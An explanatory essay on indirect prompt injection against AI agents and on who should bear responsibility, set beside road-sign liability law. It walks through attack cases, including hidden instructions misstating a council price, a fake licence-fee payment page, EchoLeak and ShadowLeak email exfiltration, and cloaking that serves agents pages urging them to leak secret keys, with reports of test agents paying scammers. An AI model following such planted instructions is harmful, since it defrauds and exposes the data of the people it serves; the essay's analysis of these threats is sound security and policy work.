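# Who is responsible for securing the environments AI agents read from

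## What AI agents read and who can change it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads material and takes actions for someone. One agent may compare insurance quotes and buy a policy, while another may sort a company's mailbox and draft replies. Much of what agents read, including web pages, incoming email, shared documents, product listings and article comments, comes from people other than those they work for. Anyone who can write in these places can try to change what an agent does next, and security researchers have documented thousands of attempts. Responsibility for preventing this, and for the losses when prevention fails, could fall on the company that builds the agent, whoever runs the site or mailbox it reads from, or the organisation that uses it. Any division of responsibility has to start from how an agent reads and who controlled the text it read.

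### From a request to an action

Suppose a resident asks an agent what the council charges for its bin-collection subscription. The agent's *context* is all the text and images the model receives when it generates its next step. It starts with standing instructions from the company that built the agent, often some more from the organisation running it, and the resident's question. The model uses these to generate a next step, here a web search, in a form that ordinary software can carry out. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context, after the question. The model then processes the whole context again and generates another step, perhaps to open the first result, and the software adds that page's text too.

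The loop continues until the model produces an answer instead of another step. An agent with access to web forms and a payment card might sign up for the subscription before it stops. No one sets the steps in advance. Each step depends on what is in the context at that moment, and from the first search onwards, the context includes content written by strangers.

The text that enters the context also differs from the page a person would see. Fetching software may reduce a page to plain text, pass on its underlying code, or include the HTTP headers, which are lines of information that a server sends before the page and browsers do not display. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested what survives this conversion, using a mock council page about bin collections. Visitors saw an annual subscription of £52. The page also contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them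 hidden from visitors, for example as white text on a white background. One told the assistant to describe the subscription as free. The extraction software dropped two of the six, which were in a code comment and an image description. The other four, including the one about the price, reached the model as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days.

### Material and instructions in one stream

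Conventional software can avoid this confusion by sending commands and data separately. If a customer types a command into the name field of a well-written booking program, the database stores it as a name. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) explains that a language model receives its instructions and data as a single stream of text. The resident's question, the council's prices and the sentence about a free subscription are all part of that stream, and the model has to work out from the words which of them to act on.

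Developers label text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and they train the model to give text from tools no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these role labels as the intended defence. But a label is another input that the model has learned to take into account, and how reliably it does so has to be tested. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites experiments in which human testers, and automated attacks that adapt to the model's responses, came close to a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

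Training a model to ignore every instruction in fetched material would not solve the problem either, because users often want their agents to follow such instructions. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to read the installation guide and follow it. In a small test by Andrews, three of Anthropic's Claude models, running in the company's coding agent, came across instructions in HTTP headers and by default did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the change in behaviour came from the user's wording, since the site's text stayed the same.

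*Tampered input* is content that someone has placed or altered to change what an agent does. When it contains instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them, it is called *indirect prompt injection*, a term that goes back to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. It is indirect because the agent fetches the attacker's words itself rather than receiving them from the attacker. Other tampered input contains no instructions. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, includes the example of fabricated statements planted in documents that an agent will later consult as fact. If Saxton's page had given a wrong price in plain view, the resident would have been misled just as well, and a filter looking for commands would have found none.

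### The parties

Several parties are involved between the writing of a page and the action an agent takes after reading it. The *agent developer* builds the model or the product around it. One company may train the model while another adds the browser, tools and standing instructions. The *content host* runs the site, mailbox service or document store the agent reads from. A *contributor* is a third party who can put content on a host's service, for example by posting a comment or sending an email. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an agent to work, chooses its tools and sets its permissions. The *user* is the person the agent acts for.

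One person or company can hold several of these positions. A consumer who connects a shopping agent to a bank card is both user and deployer, because no employer or IT department made that decision. A large software company may build an agent and also run the email service the agent reads. An attacker may be the host, a contributor, or an outsider with no permission to write anything, so this scheme does not treat the attacker as a separate position.

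### Four origins of tampered input

Who could have stopped a piece of tampered input depends on how it got to where the agent found it.

Sometimes the attacker owns the site. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python software library. The attacker had filled it with keywords so that it would rank high when people or their agents searched for help with that library. The attacker used text outside the visible page and a block of machine-readable data, of the kind search engines use, to present buying a $3.00 developer licence as the routine fix for an error message, with a link to pay by card. An agent trying to fix the error could therefore treat the payment as part of its job. Because the owner of such a site won't remove the text on request, protection has to come from those responsible for the agent and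 from businesses the attacker has to use, such as search engines and payment companies.

An owner of this kind need not be a criminal. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated seller controlled only the text attached to its own product. It could not see the customer's private information or alter the product's listed facts. The text told the customer's agent to keep the product prominent, connect it with whatever the agent knew about the customer, and offer help setting it up. GPT-5 was the agent, and six language models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the customer. Approvals of the product rose in all 18 combinations tested, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three test environments. Real customers may resist better than simulated ones. But because the recommendation could be accurate and the customer made the final choice,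 even someone who suspected harm would find it hard to prove.

A contributor can also leave material on a site whose owner means no harm. The licence-key attacker had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, with ten repositories that Zscaler traced to similar scam pages. Here GitHub was the content host and the attacker was a contributor. The repositories led to the attacker's own sites, which held the instructions, so removing the repositories would have closed one route to those sites but left the instructions online. In other cases, the contributed content itself contains the instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports finding them in third-party material such as job postings, and in comments on blogs and forums. The host of such content can delete it and screen what people post, but has no such control over a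 stranger's website.

A third route is a break-in. With a stolen editor's password, somebody could put the sentence about the free subscription on a real council's page, where the address, the design and every other fact would be genuine. This route is poorly documented. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes none of its twelve cases to a break-in, and Zscaler attributes neither of its two campaigns to one. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their finds by whether the site operator, a platform contributor or a commenter had introduced the text, so an intruder's work would presumably count as the operator's. The council example is therefore hypothetical, though it would not be technically difficult to carry out. The site's owner would be the intruder's victim, but also the party best placed to have prevented the break-in.

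The last origin lies inside the deployer's own systems, in its email and files. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's mail and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant.
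2. The assistant retrieves that email in the course of its work and follows the instructions.
3. It gathers data from beyond the email and encodes the data in an outgoing request that the attacker can observe.

The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The researchers carried out the attack under controlled conditions. Microsoft fixed its service and reported no known attacks on customers using the flaw.

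The EchoLeak email was stored inside the organisation but written by someone outside it, as is most of what arrives in a mailbox. An employer can restrict who edits its internal documents, but a business usually needs to accept email from strangers. The deployer may also be unable to see an attack in progress. In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, a crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, connected to a Gmail account, to look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request could be missing from the records of the user's browser and the employer's security software because it went out from the provider's own servers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. There is no evidence that either EchoLeak or ShadowLeak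 was used in a campaign against real victims.

### How common tampering is

Khodayari and colleagues made the most thorough count of prompt injections on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites. They looked for 3,963 phrases, mostly variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 candidates. Many were false positives, since tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. After two reviewers sorted the candidates, 12,075 instances remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 sites, or roughly one page in 124,000 and one site in 87,000.

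The reviewers also recorded who had introduced each instance:

| Who introduced the text | Instances | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributor, e.g. in a job posting | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Commenter | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Site operators thus appear to have placed four-fifths of the instances themselves, though some may have come from break-ins. Commenters are more prominent when sites are counted instead, because an operator can repeat one line across thousands of pages. Commenters left instructions on 81 sites, nearly half as many as operators did. Hosts may have had time to notice the problem, since 65.8% of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

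Most of this text has little to do with theft. Khodayari and colleagues enlarged their collection to 15,387 instances by querying two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and sorted the instances by purpose, allowing more than one label for each. Of these, 8,469 were meant to make a model produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. Objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material made up 4,093, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. Another 1,521 were meant to promote a product, a source or a job candidate, or to shape reputations in similar ways. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential data. The enlarged collection covers 2,042 sites, but this figure does not show how common such text is, because the two additional engines returned only pages that matched the phrases, and 1,018 of the sites are there because of a single recurring formula.

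Andrews, writing for the security company Signals Corps, examined only the HTTP headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. In that sample, 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, nearly always for an ordinary purpose such as pointing an agent to a file written for it. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and Andrews classed 22 of those as pranks. Thirty sites in 217 million responses is in the same range as Khodayari and colleagues' 179 operator-run sites in 1.2 billion, although the two studies searched different material almost a year apart. Their agreement is some evidence that explicit injection exists on the archived public web but is rare.

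Malicious prompt injection on the web may be growing. Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for it, using Gemini and then human reviewers to remove false alarms. In April 2026, it reported that malicious cases had risen 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no totals, so the rise could be from a very small base. Google also found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet using published research on data theft at scale. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

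Security companies describe the serious minority in more detail. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an automated ad checker approve it. Other pages in its collection tried to make agents delete databases, buy running shoes or transfer $5,000. In Unit 42's monitoring data, 28.6% of cases aimed to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but it too gives percentages without totals. The vendors' reports are not independent of one another. The running-shoe site also appears in Zscaler's list of sites connected with the licence-key scam. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that a third company, Forcepoint, found one page with a ready-made PayPal transaction and another that steered agents to a donation link. Unit 42 describes one page of each kind too, so some of these may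 be the same pages.

The studies' findings also depend on their methods. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the text was invisible to human visitors, whereas Unit 42 found 37.8% of its cases in plain view. About half of the instances in the larger study were in HTTP headers, which visitors don't see in a browser, and Unit 42's list of delivery methods does not include headers.

All of these scans miss places where agents do some of their most sensitive work. Common Crawl does not reach mailboxes, company files or most social media, so the counts exclude attacks like EchoLeak. A site can also serve tampered text only to visitors it classes as agents. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classed the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classed the archive's crawler as one. This does not prove misuse, but it shows that sites already distinguish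 AI bots from other visitors. Searches for known English phrases miss unusual wording, other languages, text inside images, and false statements that contain no command.

Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of prompt injection on the 10,000 most popular sites than on lower-ranked ones, which suggests that agents doing everyday tasks encounter it less often than the number of affected pages implies. But an attacker who plants keywords for a particular search can reverse this for agents that run that search.

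The available evidence on how often models follow injected instructions comes from tests, since none of the scans shows how often working agents did. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found, presented each to 13 models in four formats, and asked the models to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text, and 8% for small models given plain text. It was only 0.2% for the raw server response, partly because some inputs were too long for some models to handle. In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. The models only had to write summaries and had no tools, and the study did not test whether a corrupted summary would lead to a harmful action.

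Zscaler did test how agents act. It gave an agent a browser, a payment tool with no spending limit and a sandbox with no real money, and sent it to the licence-key page. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested. For the second campaign, a fake version of the cryptocurrency site DeBank, the models had to decide which addresses to trust. None accepted the fake when they could compare it with the genuine site, but one model accepted it without the genuine site for comparison, and a different one did when it saw the fake page alone. It is not known whether any agent outside a laboratory has paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier schemes. Unit 42 likewise knows of no confirmed case of an attack succeeding against an ad checker in actual use.

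These low rates are compatible with the near-100% success of skilled testers. The attack text now on the web is mostly crude, fixed and not addressed to any particular agent, and current models usually ignore it. A survey of web pages doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who has chosen a target and can keep trying.

### The accountability gap

Franklin and colleagues compare resistance to such content with a self-driving car's ability to reject tampered road signs. They propose that future policy distinguish content that misleads an agent only because of the agent's own limitations from active traps, which are built to manipulate or exploit visiting agents. If the council's page lists last year's price above this year's and the agent picks the wrong one, the page belongs in the first category, because no one set out to deceive the agent. Franklin and colleagues argue that a website that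 turns its content into a weapon moves from passive hosting to an active cyber-attack.

That reasoning fits a site whose owner is the attacker. It fits less well when a contributor or an intruder wrote the text. The content is then an active trap, but the site's owner may have done nothing, so classifying the content is not enough to classify the parties. Intent can also be unclear. Google found site owners who instruct AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. It classed this as helpful guidance, but noted that the same instruction would be malicious if the added context were false. Somebody also has to identify the trap before anyone can argue about who set it, and Franklin and colleagues expect that to be difficult because an agent may have read a great deal before it went wrong and the effects may appear long afterwards.

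They call the unresolved legal problem the "Accountability Gap". They write that if a compromised agent commits a financial crime, there is no settled law on how to divide liability among the agent operator, the model provider and the domain owner. These correspond to the deployer, the agent developer and the content host. They leave out the contributor, who is the wrongdoer in two of the four origins (a post on an honest site and an email from outside). In EchoLeak, Microsoft held two of the three roles, because it had built the assistant and also ran the service that held the organisation's data.

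How much the operator, the model provider and the domain owner each have at stake depends on where the harmful text came from. In the licence-key scam, the domain owner is the thief, so the victim can expect to recover little from them, and the operator bears the loss unless the model provider has to share it. When a stranger's comment or an intruder's edit did the damage, the domain owner is an identifiable organisation that may have money and insurance, but it can argue that it didn't write the text.

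## What a road authority owes the people who read its signs

When a thief takes a stop sign and two cars collide at the junction, the road authority can argue that somebody else did the damage, as the owner of a tampered website can. American courts sometimes accept that argument, depending mostly on what the authority knew, how long it had known, and whether the sign in the complaint had ever been there. The duty to keep signs legible is made up of several duties, covering how signs look, how they age and what happens after somebody damages one, and each has its own limits.

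### Design and upkeep

In the United States, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD) specifies what road signs, signals and markings look like. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) issues it as a regulation that covers every public road and private roads open to public travel. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023), the rule that adopted the current 11th edition, justifies uniformity by drivers' expectations, since people react more predictably to a sign they have often seen in the same form and the same sort of place. The Manual leaves road layout to local authorities.

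A standard design does not help a driver who cannot see the sign. Most signs have a retroreflective surface, which returns headlamp light towards the driver but wears out over time. Since June 2014, agencies have had to use some method of keeping regulatory and warning signs, such as stop signs and curve warnings, above minimum levels of retroreflectivity. FHWA's *Retroreflectivity Maintenance Methods* describes five methods. In a night-time visual inspection, a trained inspector drives the roads after dark and lists the signs that look too dim. One version of the procedure requires an inspector aged 60 or over, presumably because most drivers can read a sign that an older person can read. Under the expected-life method, the agency records when each sign went up and replaces it, without inspecting it, at the age when such material usually fails in that region. An agency can also monitor a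 small sample of control signs, perhaps in a maintenance yard, and replace all the signs they represent before the sample drops below the minimum. The other two methods are measuring each sign with an instrument and replacing every sign in an area at fixed intervals.

The federal requirement is to run a reasonable process, so an agency that uses one of these methods properly complies even if some of its signs are too dim on a given night. FHWA accepts that inspectors miss signs, that dew and frost dim good ones, and that a sign that fails inspection will stay up for a while before anyone replaces it. The Manual sets no deadline for replacement.

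Enforcement is also light. FHWA neither approves these methods nor monitors whether local agencies use them, according to its FAQ page *Sign Retroreflectivity*. An agency that ignores the Manual risks losing federal road money and being sued. Local officials took the risk of lawsuits seriously. In a 1998 survey, two-thirds of responding agencies expected more lawsuits once there was a numerical minimum for lawyers to cite, and at workshops in 2002 officials asked for a choice of methods. FHWA advises agencies to keep records of what they do, partly because the records help in court.

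Breaking the Manual's rules does not automatically make an agency liable. In *Liability of State and Local Governments for Negligence*, Thomas surveyed American cases up to the mid-1970s for the Transportation Research Board. He describes a Louisiana case in which the court treated a breach of the highway department's manual as evidence of negligence that other evidence could outweigh.

A maintenance schedule also does nothing about a sign that a storm flattens the day after an inspection. FHWA points out that an agency replacing its signs in batches must still repair the ones that drivers knock down or vandals damage between replacements. Courts decide whether the agency acted soon enough, usually by considering what notice it had of the damage.

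### Repair after notice

*Notice* is knowledge of a defect. An authority has actual notice when somebody reports a missing sign. It has constructive notice when the sign has been missing long enough that a reasonably careful authority would have found out. Under the general American rule, as Thomas states it, the authority has no duty to act until it has either kind of notice, and it then has a reasonable time to make the repair. The rule does not require notice of what the authority's own employees have done, because the law assumes that the authority knows.

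A reasonable time to replace a sign can be longer than the time between a report and a crash. At about 4.30 on a January afternoon in 1982, a stop sign blew down in Jefferson City, Tennessee. A college security guard rang the police dispatcher, who tried the department that replaced signs, found that it had closed at four, and then failed to reach a foreman. Two cars collided at the junction at about 6.30. The trial judge decided that two hours had not been enough time, and the Court of Appeals of Tennessee upheld the decision in *Bryant v. Jefferson City* (1985). The case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the appeal judges said that reasonable minds could differ about whether the city had been negligent, and they upheld the ruling because the evidence did not weigh clearly enough against it. Another trial judge might have found the city negligent for having nobody on call to replace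 a stop sign after four o'clock, and might also have been upheld.

A claim against a road authority usually fails if the authority had no notice of the hazard. In *Thomas C. Ferrebee, Jr. vs. Division of Highways* (1992), the West Virginia Legislature's Court of Claims denied a driver's claim for $291.75 in damage to his exhaust and oil pan. He had run over the stub of a broken stop sign at five in the morning, in rain and fog. The highways division heard about the sign the next day and replaced it immediately. The driver had to prove that the division knew or should have known about it earlier, and he could not. The court added that the state is "neither an insurer nor a guarantor" of road users' safety. The case has little to do with reading signs, since the driver hit the remains of one and did not claim that its absence had misled him.

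Constructive notice causes more argument, because no fixed number of days establishes it. In the Town of Islip, New York, three residents swore that a stop sign near their homes had been missing for at least 13 days before a crash. The trial court dismissed the claims against the town because it considered 13 days too short. In *Herrera v. Moran* (2000), the New York Appellate Division reinstated the claims, holding that a court could not rule as a matter of law that 13 days was too short for the town to notice the missing sign and replace it. The decision left open for trial whether the town was negligent. The court also rejected the town's argument that, under its own code, only written notice of a missing sign counted.

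In *Webee v. State* (1985), the Illinois Court of Claims denied a family's claims over a crash, even though the stop sign at the intersection had been missing for between 30 days and six weeks. In December 1979, Debra Clark drove up a gravel road she had never used before, with her two-year-old daughter beside her, and entered a state highway without stopping. A car on the highway hit theirs and seriously injured both of them. One local man had noticed that the sign was gone but had not reported it, because highway department trucks and state police used the highway so often.

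The court gave two reasons, either of which would have been enough. The first was that the state had no constructive notice. People are slower to notice a missing sign on a quiet country road than in a town, so the court allowed the state more time. A trooper drove along the highway about every other day, but there was no evidence that any trooper regularly used the gravel road. The state inspected the district's 25,000 or more signs at least once a year, and it had found this one in place in February. Because nobody found the sign near its post, the court concluded that someone had probably stolen or removed it. Only continuous inspection of every sign could have prevented that, and the court thought this was unreasonable to require. The second reason was that Clark should have given way to the other car whether or not there was a sign.

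Notice depends on somebody bothering to report. The witness in *Webee* assumed that the state already knew, and the court held that it did not. A rule that protects an authority until it has notice also gives it little reason to look for problems, unless courts are strict about what it should have found. The court in *Webee* treated a yearly inspection as sufficient and doubted that inspecting twice or even four times a year would have revealed the gap soon enough.

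These decisions require authorities to take reasonable care, not to guarantee a safe road. None of the four ended with an authority paying damages, but authorities can lose. Thomas quotes a legal survey that found claims strongest where an authority failed to replace a sign removed by unauthorised people, or put a fallen one back up, within a reasonable time. The thief's wrongdoing doesn't excuse an authority that knows about the theft and does nothing. In a 1969 Arizona case, a traffic signal was showing green to drivers on both roads. Two accidents had already happened there that day, and the repair after the first had not worked. The court held that the state had a duty to keep its signals reasonably safe. A false green light removes the reason to slow down that a careful driver would still have at a junction with a missing sign.

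### Deciding to put up a sign

Many American courts treat the decision to put up a sign differently from the job of maintaining it. Deciding whether a junction needs a stop sign means weighing it against other junctions and other uses of the money, and judges have been reluctant to let juries redo that work. Thomas gives as the leading example a 1960 New York case, *Weiss v. Fote*, about how long traffic lights should allow for one stream of cars to clear before the next gets a green light. A city board had approved the interval after studying the traffic, and the court would not let a jury substitute its own view. Under this rule, called discretionary immunity, a public body does not have to pay damages for a choice that the law left to its judgment.

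The reasoning changes once the sign is up, because drivers rely on it and keeping it upright involves little policy. An Iowa statute, quoted in the National Academies' *Effect of MUTCD on Tort Liability of Government Transportation Agencies* (2014), makes this distinction. In a negligence case, a court may not assign the state or a municipality any percentage of fault for failing to install a stop sign or other regulatory sign, but it may do so for "failure to maintain the device" if the sign is already there. Six state transportation departments reported in the same study that their states had laws exempting them from liability for not providing features such as signs.

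One objection is that this rewards doing nothing. A town that never puts up a warning sign before a sharp bend could be safer from lawsuits than one that puts up a sign and lets bushes grow over it. Courts have limited the problem by finding a duty to warn where a road is unusually dangerous. A Kentucky court, for example, held that the state should have put speed signs or barriers at a 117-degree curve. But authorities are still protected when they don't warn of ordinary hazards. The justification has to be that drivers without a sign are no worse off than they were before, while drivers who have come to expect one may be worse off when they can't see it.

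States draw the line in different places. In 1974, Alaska's supreme court held that painting lines and placing signs near a campground entrance was routine work, which carried no immunity. In 1972, a New Jersey court treated the failure to post a speed or warning sign at a curve as a protected choice. Some courts have gone further and protected cities even for neglecting signs they had already installed, reasoning that directing traffic is a function of government. A Florida appeals court restated that rule in 1975 but criticized it, writing that people's rights should not depend on "such artificial distinctions". Thomas found that newer decisions were narrowing the immunity. His survey is about half a century old, so it is a better guide to the arguments than to any one state's current law.

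### Drivers, and people who tamper with signs

The Tennessee court described a road authority's duty as keeping streets reasonably safe for people who are themselves taking reasonable care. In *Webee*, Clark could see that she was coming from a gravel road to a state highway. The ground was flat and the day clear, and from 200 to 300 feet back she could see at least 400 feet along the highway in the direction the other car came from. She also testified that every junction like this one she had known had a stop sign. The court counted this against her because it showed she knew that highway traffic would have priority. Seeing a junction can therefore give drivers some of the warning a sign would. Where fault is divided by percentage, as in Iowa, a careless driver and a careless authority can each bear part of the loss.

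The person who removed the sign is usually the most blameworthy, and commits a crime. American states commonly make it an offence to remove, deface or alter an official sign. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with traffic equipment intentionally, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. But criminal law does little for an injured driver if nobody knows who removed the sign, as in *Webee*. That is one reason drivers claim against the authority, which is easy to find and can pay.

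### The narrower English duty

English law requires less of road authorities than Iowa's statute does. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a woman driving towards the crest of a country road braked when she saw a bus, skidded into it and was severely injured. She argued that the council should have painted "SLOW" on the road before the crest. The road had carried such a marking years earlier, but it had disappeared. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected her claim. It held that the council's statutory duty to maintain the highway covered the road itself, not signs or painted warnings, and that its general duty to promote road safety did not give injured people a right to damages. Under the American distinction, she could at least have argued that the council had failed to maintain a marking it had once provided.

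An English authority can still be liable for a danger it creates. In *Bird v Pearce* (1979), a council resurfaced a road and covered the white lines that marked where drivers on a side road had to give way. It put up no temporary warning, and two cars collided. The Court of Appeal held the council partly responsible because its work had removed markings that were part of a consistent local system, and drivers on the main road were relying on others to obey them. The two cases are compatible if the test is whether the authority made the road more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. On that test, a council that lets a warning fade is much less likely to be liable than one that covers it up.

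### Signs for machines

All of these rules were developed for human readers. The 2023 edition of the American Manual (MUTCD) added a part called *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*, but it "does not require agencies to use these provisions", and most of them are recommendations: lines at least six inches wide, consistent placement of signals, prompt replacement of damaged signs, and removal of signs that no longer serve a purpose. The stated reason is that driving software copes badly with inconsistency and has limited ability to fill in gaps. The part does not address signs altered to fool a camera.

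The part contains one binding rule about signs, which protects people. If an agency adds a machine-readable graphic to a sign, the graphic must be invisible to the human eye and must not make the sign look worse to drivers. The rule therefore allows a sign to carry information that drivers can't see or check, so they have to trust the agency that put it there.

The Manual mostly assumes that what is good for human drivers is also good for machines. In *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits*, Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2024) tested how well cameras capture ordinary signs. They drove past 100 sign locations in Virginia and North Carolina on eight trips, photographing the signs from 200, 400 and 500 feet away, and rated the lettering in each picture from 0 (unreadable) to 5 (perfectly clear). By day, the lettering was easy to read at all three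 distances, although small letters were harder to read from further away. The average score rose from 2.93 for eight-inch letters to 3.83 for twelve-inch ones, and in daylight larger letters did not raise it further. Signs above the road scored better than signs beside it, which traffic often hid from the camera. At night, the lettering was hard to read.

The night-time result is hard to interpret. Only 210 of the 1,257 ratings came from night pictures, and many of those pictures were blurry. The team also relied on people's ratings of photographs to estimate what good software could read. An unreadable picture could mean that the sign needed better lighting or larger letters, or that the car needed a better camera. Kassing and colleagues recommend improving both signs and cameras. A road authority controls only the signs, so even a well-kept sign may be unreadable to a car whose maker saved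 money on cameras.

Britain is trying to avoid the problem by giving vehicles the rules as data. Most speed limits, parking restrictions, one-way streets and road closures there come from traffic regulation orders, legal documents that local authorities make and usually keep on paper. Section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require authorities to supply the contents of these orders in a set digital format. It came into force on 15 May 2026, according to the entry *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* in Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law.

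The section gives ministers a power, and authorities don't have to do anything until ministers use it. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* describes the planned mandate for England as "subject to necessary legislation coming into force". Moran's *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders* (January 2025) reported that the department was consulting on what authorities would have to send and when. The regulations had not gone before Parliament by 29 September 2026, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. AppyWay sells software for producing digital orders, so it has an interest in making the deadline seem close. It expects councils to have about 12 weeks to comply once the regulations pass, and expects the requirement to apply only to new orders. It also reports that the government has promised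 each highway authority in England £37,000 towards the cost.

Authorities can already take part voluntarily. TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025) reported in December that the government had opened a public trial of the central data service, after a private trial with more than 30 organisations. Anyone may use the data for free. A vehicle could use it to look up the speed limit where a sign is missing, dirty or hidden behind a lorry, and tampering with the sign would not change the data.

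But the data records the order, which may differ from the signs at the roadside, and it can contain errors. The government's guidance, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), explains that a digital order is an extract with no legal force, so if somebody types 40 where the order sets 30, the limit is still 30. A car that relied on the data would then break the law along the whole road, and the roadside sign, if the car's camera could read it, would be the first evidence of the error.

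## How far web content resembles road signs

Drivers can rely on road signs largely because a known authority puts them up, inspects them, and must repair damage within a reasonable time once it has notice. An agent that reads a price or an installation guide on a web page relies on that page much as a driver relies on a speed limit sign, so agents also seem to need someone to secure the pages they read. This argument is attractive because it does not depend on developers building a model that reliably ignores hostile text, which nobody has yet done.

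Franklin and colleagues also use the comparison, but they want vehicles to "recognise and reject tampered road signs", which puts the burden on whoever builds the vehicle. The two versions are compatible, since a road can have both an authority that repairs signs and cars that reject damaged ones. But after a loss, an agent developer would prefer the version that makes the road authority responsible, while a website owner would prefer the one that makes the vehicle's builder responsible.

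The argument also overstates the authority's role. Road signs are safe to rely on partly because few people gain from tampering with them. Someone who alters a stop sign has to travel to the junction, earns nothing, and affects only the traffic that passes. The owner of the licence-key site, by contrast, put up one set of pages and could ask every agent that found them for $3.00. Even if every site had a diligent owner, the web would probably attract more tampering than roads do.

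### Who controls the page

For the comparison to carry a duty over from roads to web pages, five things that are roughly true of roads should also be true of the web. How far they are depends on where the tampered input came from:

| Premise | Attacker's own site | Contributor's text on an honest site | Break-in at an honest site | Deployer's own files and mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known authority controls the content | No | Partly | Yes | Files yes, mail partly |
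| The authority is not the attacker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone sees the same thing | No | Usually | Depends on the access gained | Files yes, mail no |
| The reader has other evidence | Often | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| The vocabulary is small and fixed | No | No | No | Rarely |

A driver who finds a stop sign missing can work out which authority is responsible for the junction. Individual websites have owners, but no organisation is responsible for the web as a whole. The comparison with a known road authority fits best when an intruder has altered an honest owner's page. For example, a council that publishes its bin-collection prices wrote the page, decides who can edit it, and can restore the correct text.

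The comparison with road signs fits less well when contributors write the content. A forum's owner can delete a comment but didn't write it, and may not have seen it before it appeared. A road authority would be in a similar position if anyone could bolt a sign to its posts and leave it there until somebody complained. A company's mailbox has the same weakness because outsiders can write the messages that arrive in it.

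The premise that the authority is not the attacker matters even more. The American rules on road signs assume that an authority is careless at worst. Inspection, notice and a reasonable time for repair give a careless authority a reason to take more care, but they would do nothing about one that put up false signs to make money. On the web, site operators appear to have placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted, often to keep machines out or to object to the reuse of their material. Many of these operators also never wanted automated readers, whereas a road authority builds its roads for the public to use.

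### Pages that change with the visitor

People can report a problem with a stop sign because everyone who approaches it sees the same thing. The security guard in Jefferson City could see that the sign had blown down, and drivers coming to the junction would also find it missing. A web server, by contrast, responds to each request separately and can send different pages to different visitors.

*Cloaking* means sending one version of a page to people and another to automated systems. Franklin and colleagues explain that attackers have used it to get past security scanners, by sending the scanner a harmless page and human visitors a malicious one. Attackers who target agents do the reverse, sending the malicious page to the agent and the harmless one to people.

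Franklin and colleagues summarise a 2025 account by Zychlinski of how a site could do this. A script checks each visitor's browser settings, network address and behaviour, and looks for traces of browser automation software. If these suggest that the visitor is an agent, the server sends a page that looks identical but contains instructions, for example to misuse the agent's tools or to send out its environment variables, which are settings that often include secret keys. The attacker can also have a script add the instructions while the page loads, so someone who downloaded the original document to check it would not find them.

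Zychlinski's account makes cloaking against agents a credible method, and some sites already distinguish AI bots from other visitors, but nobody has counted the sites that use cloaking in this way.

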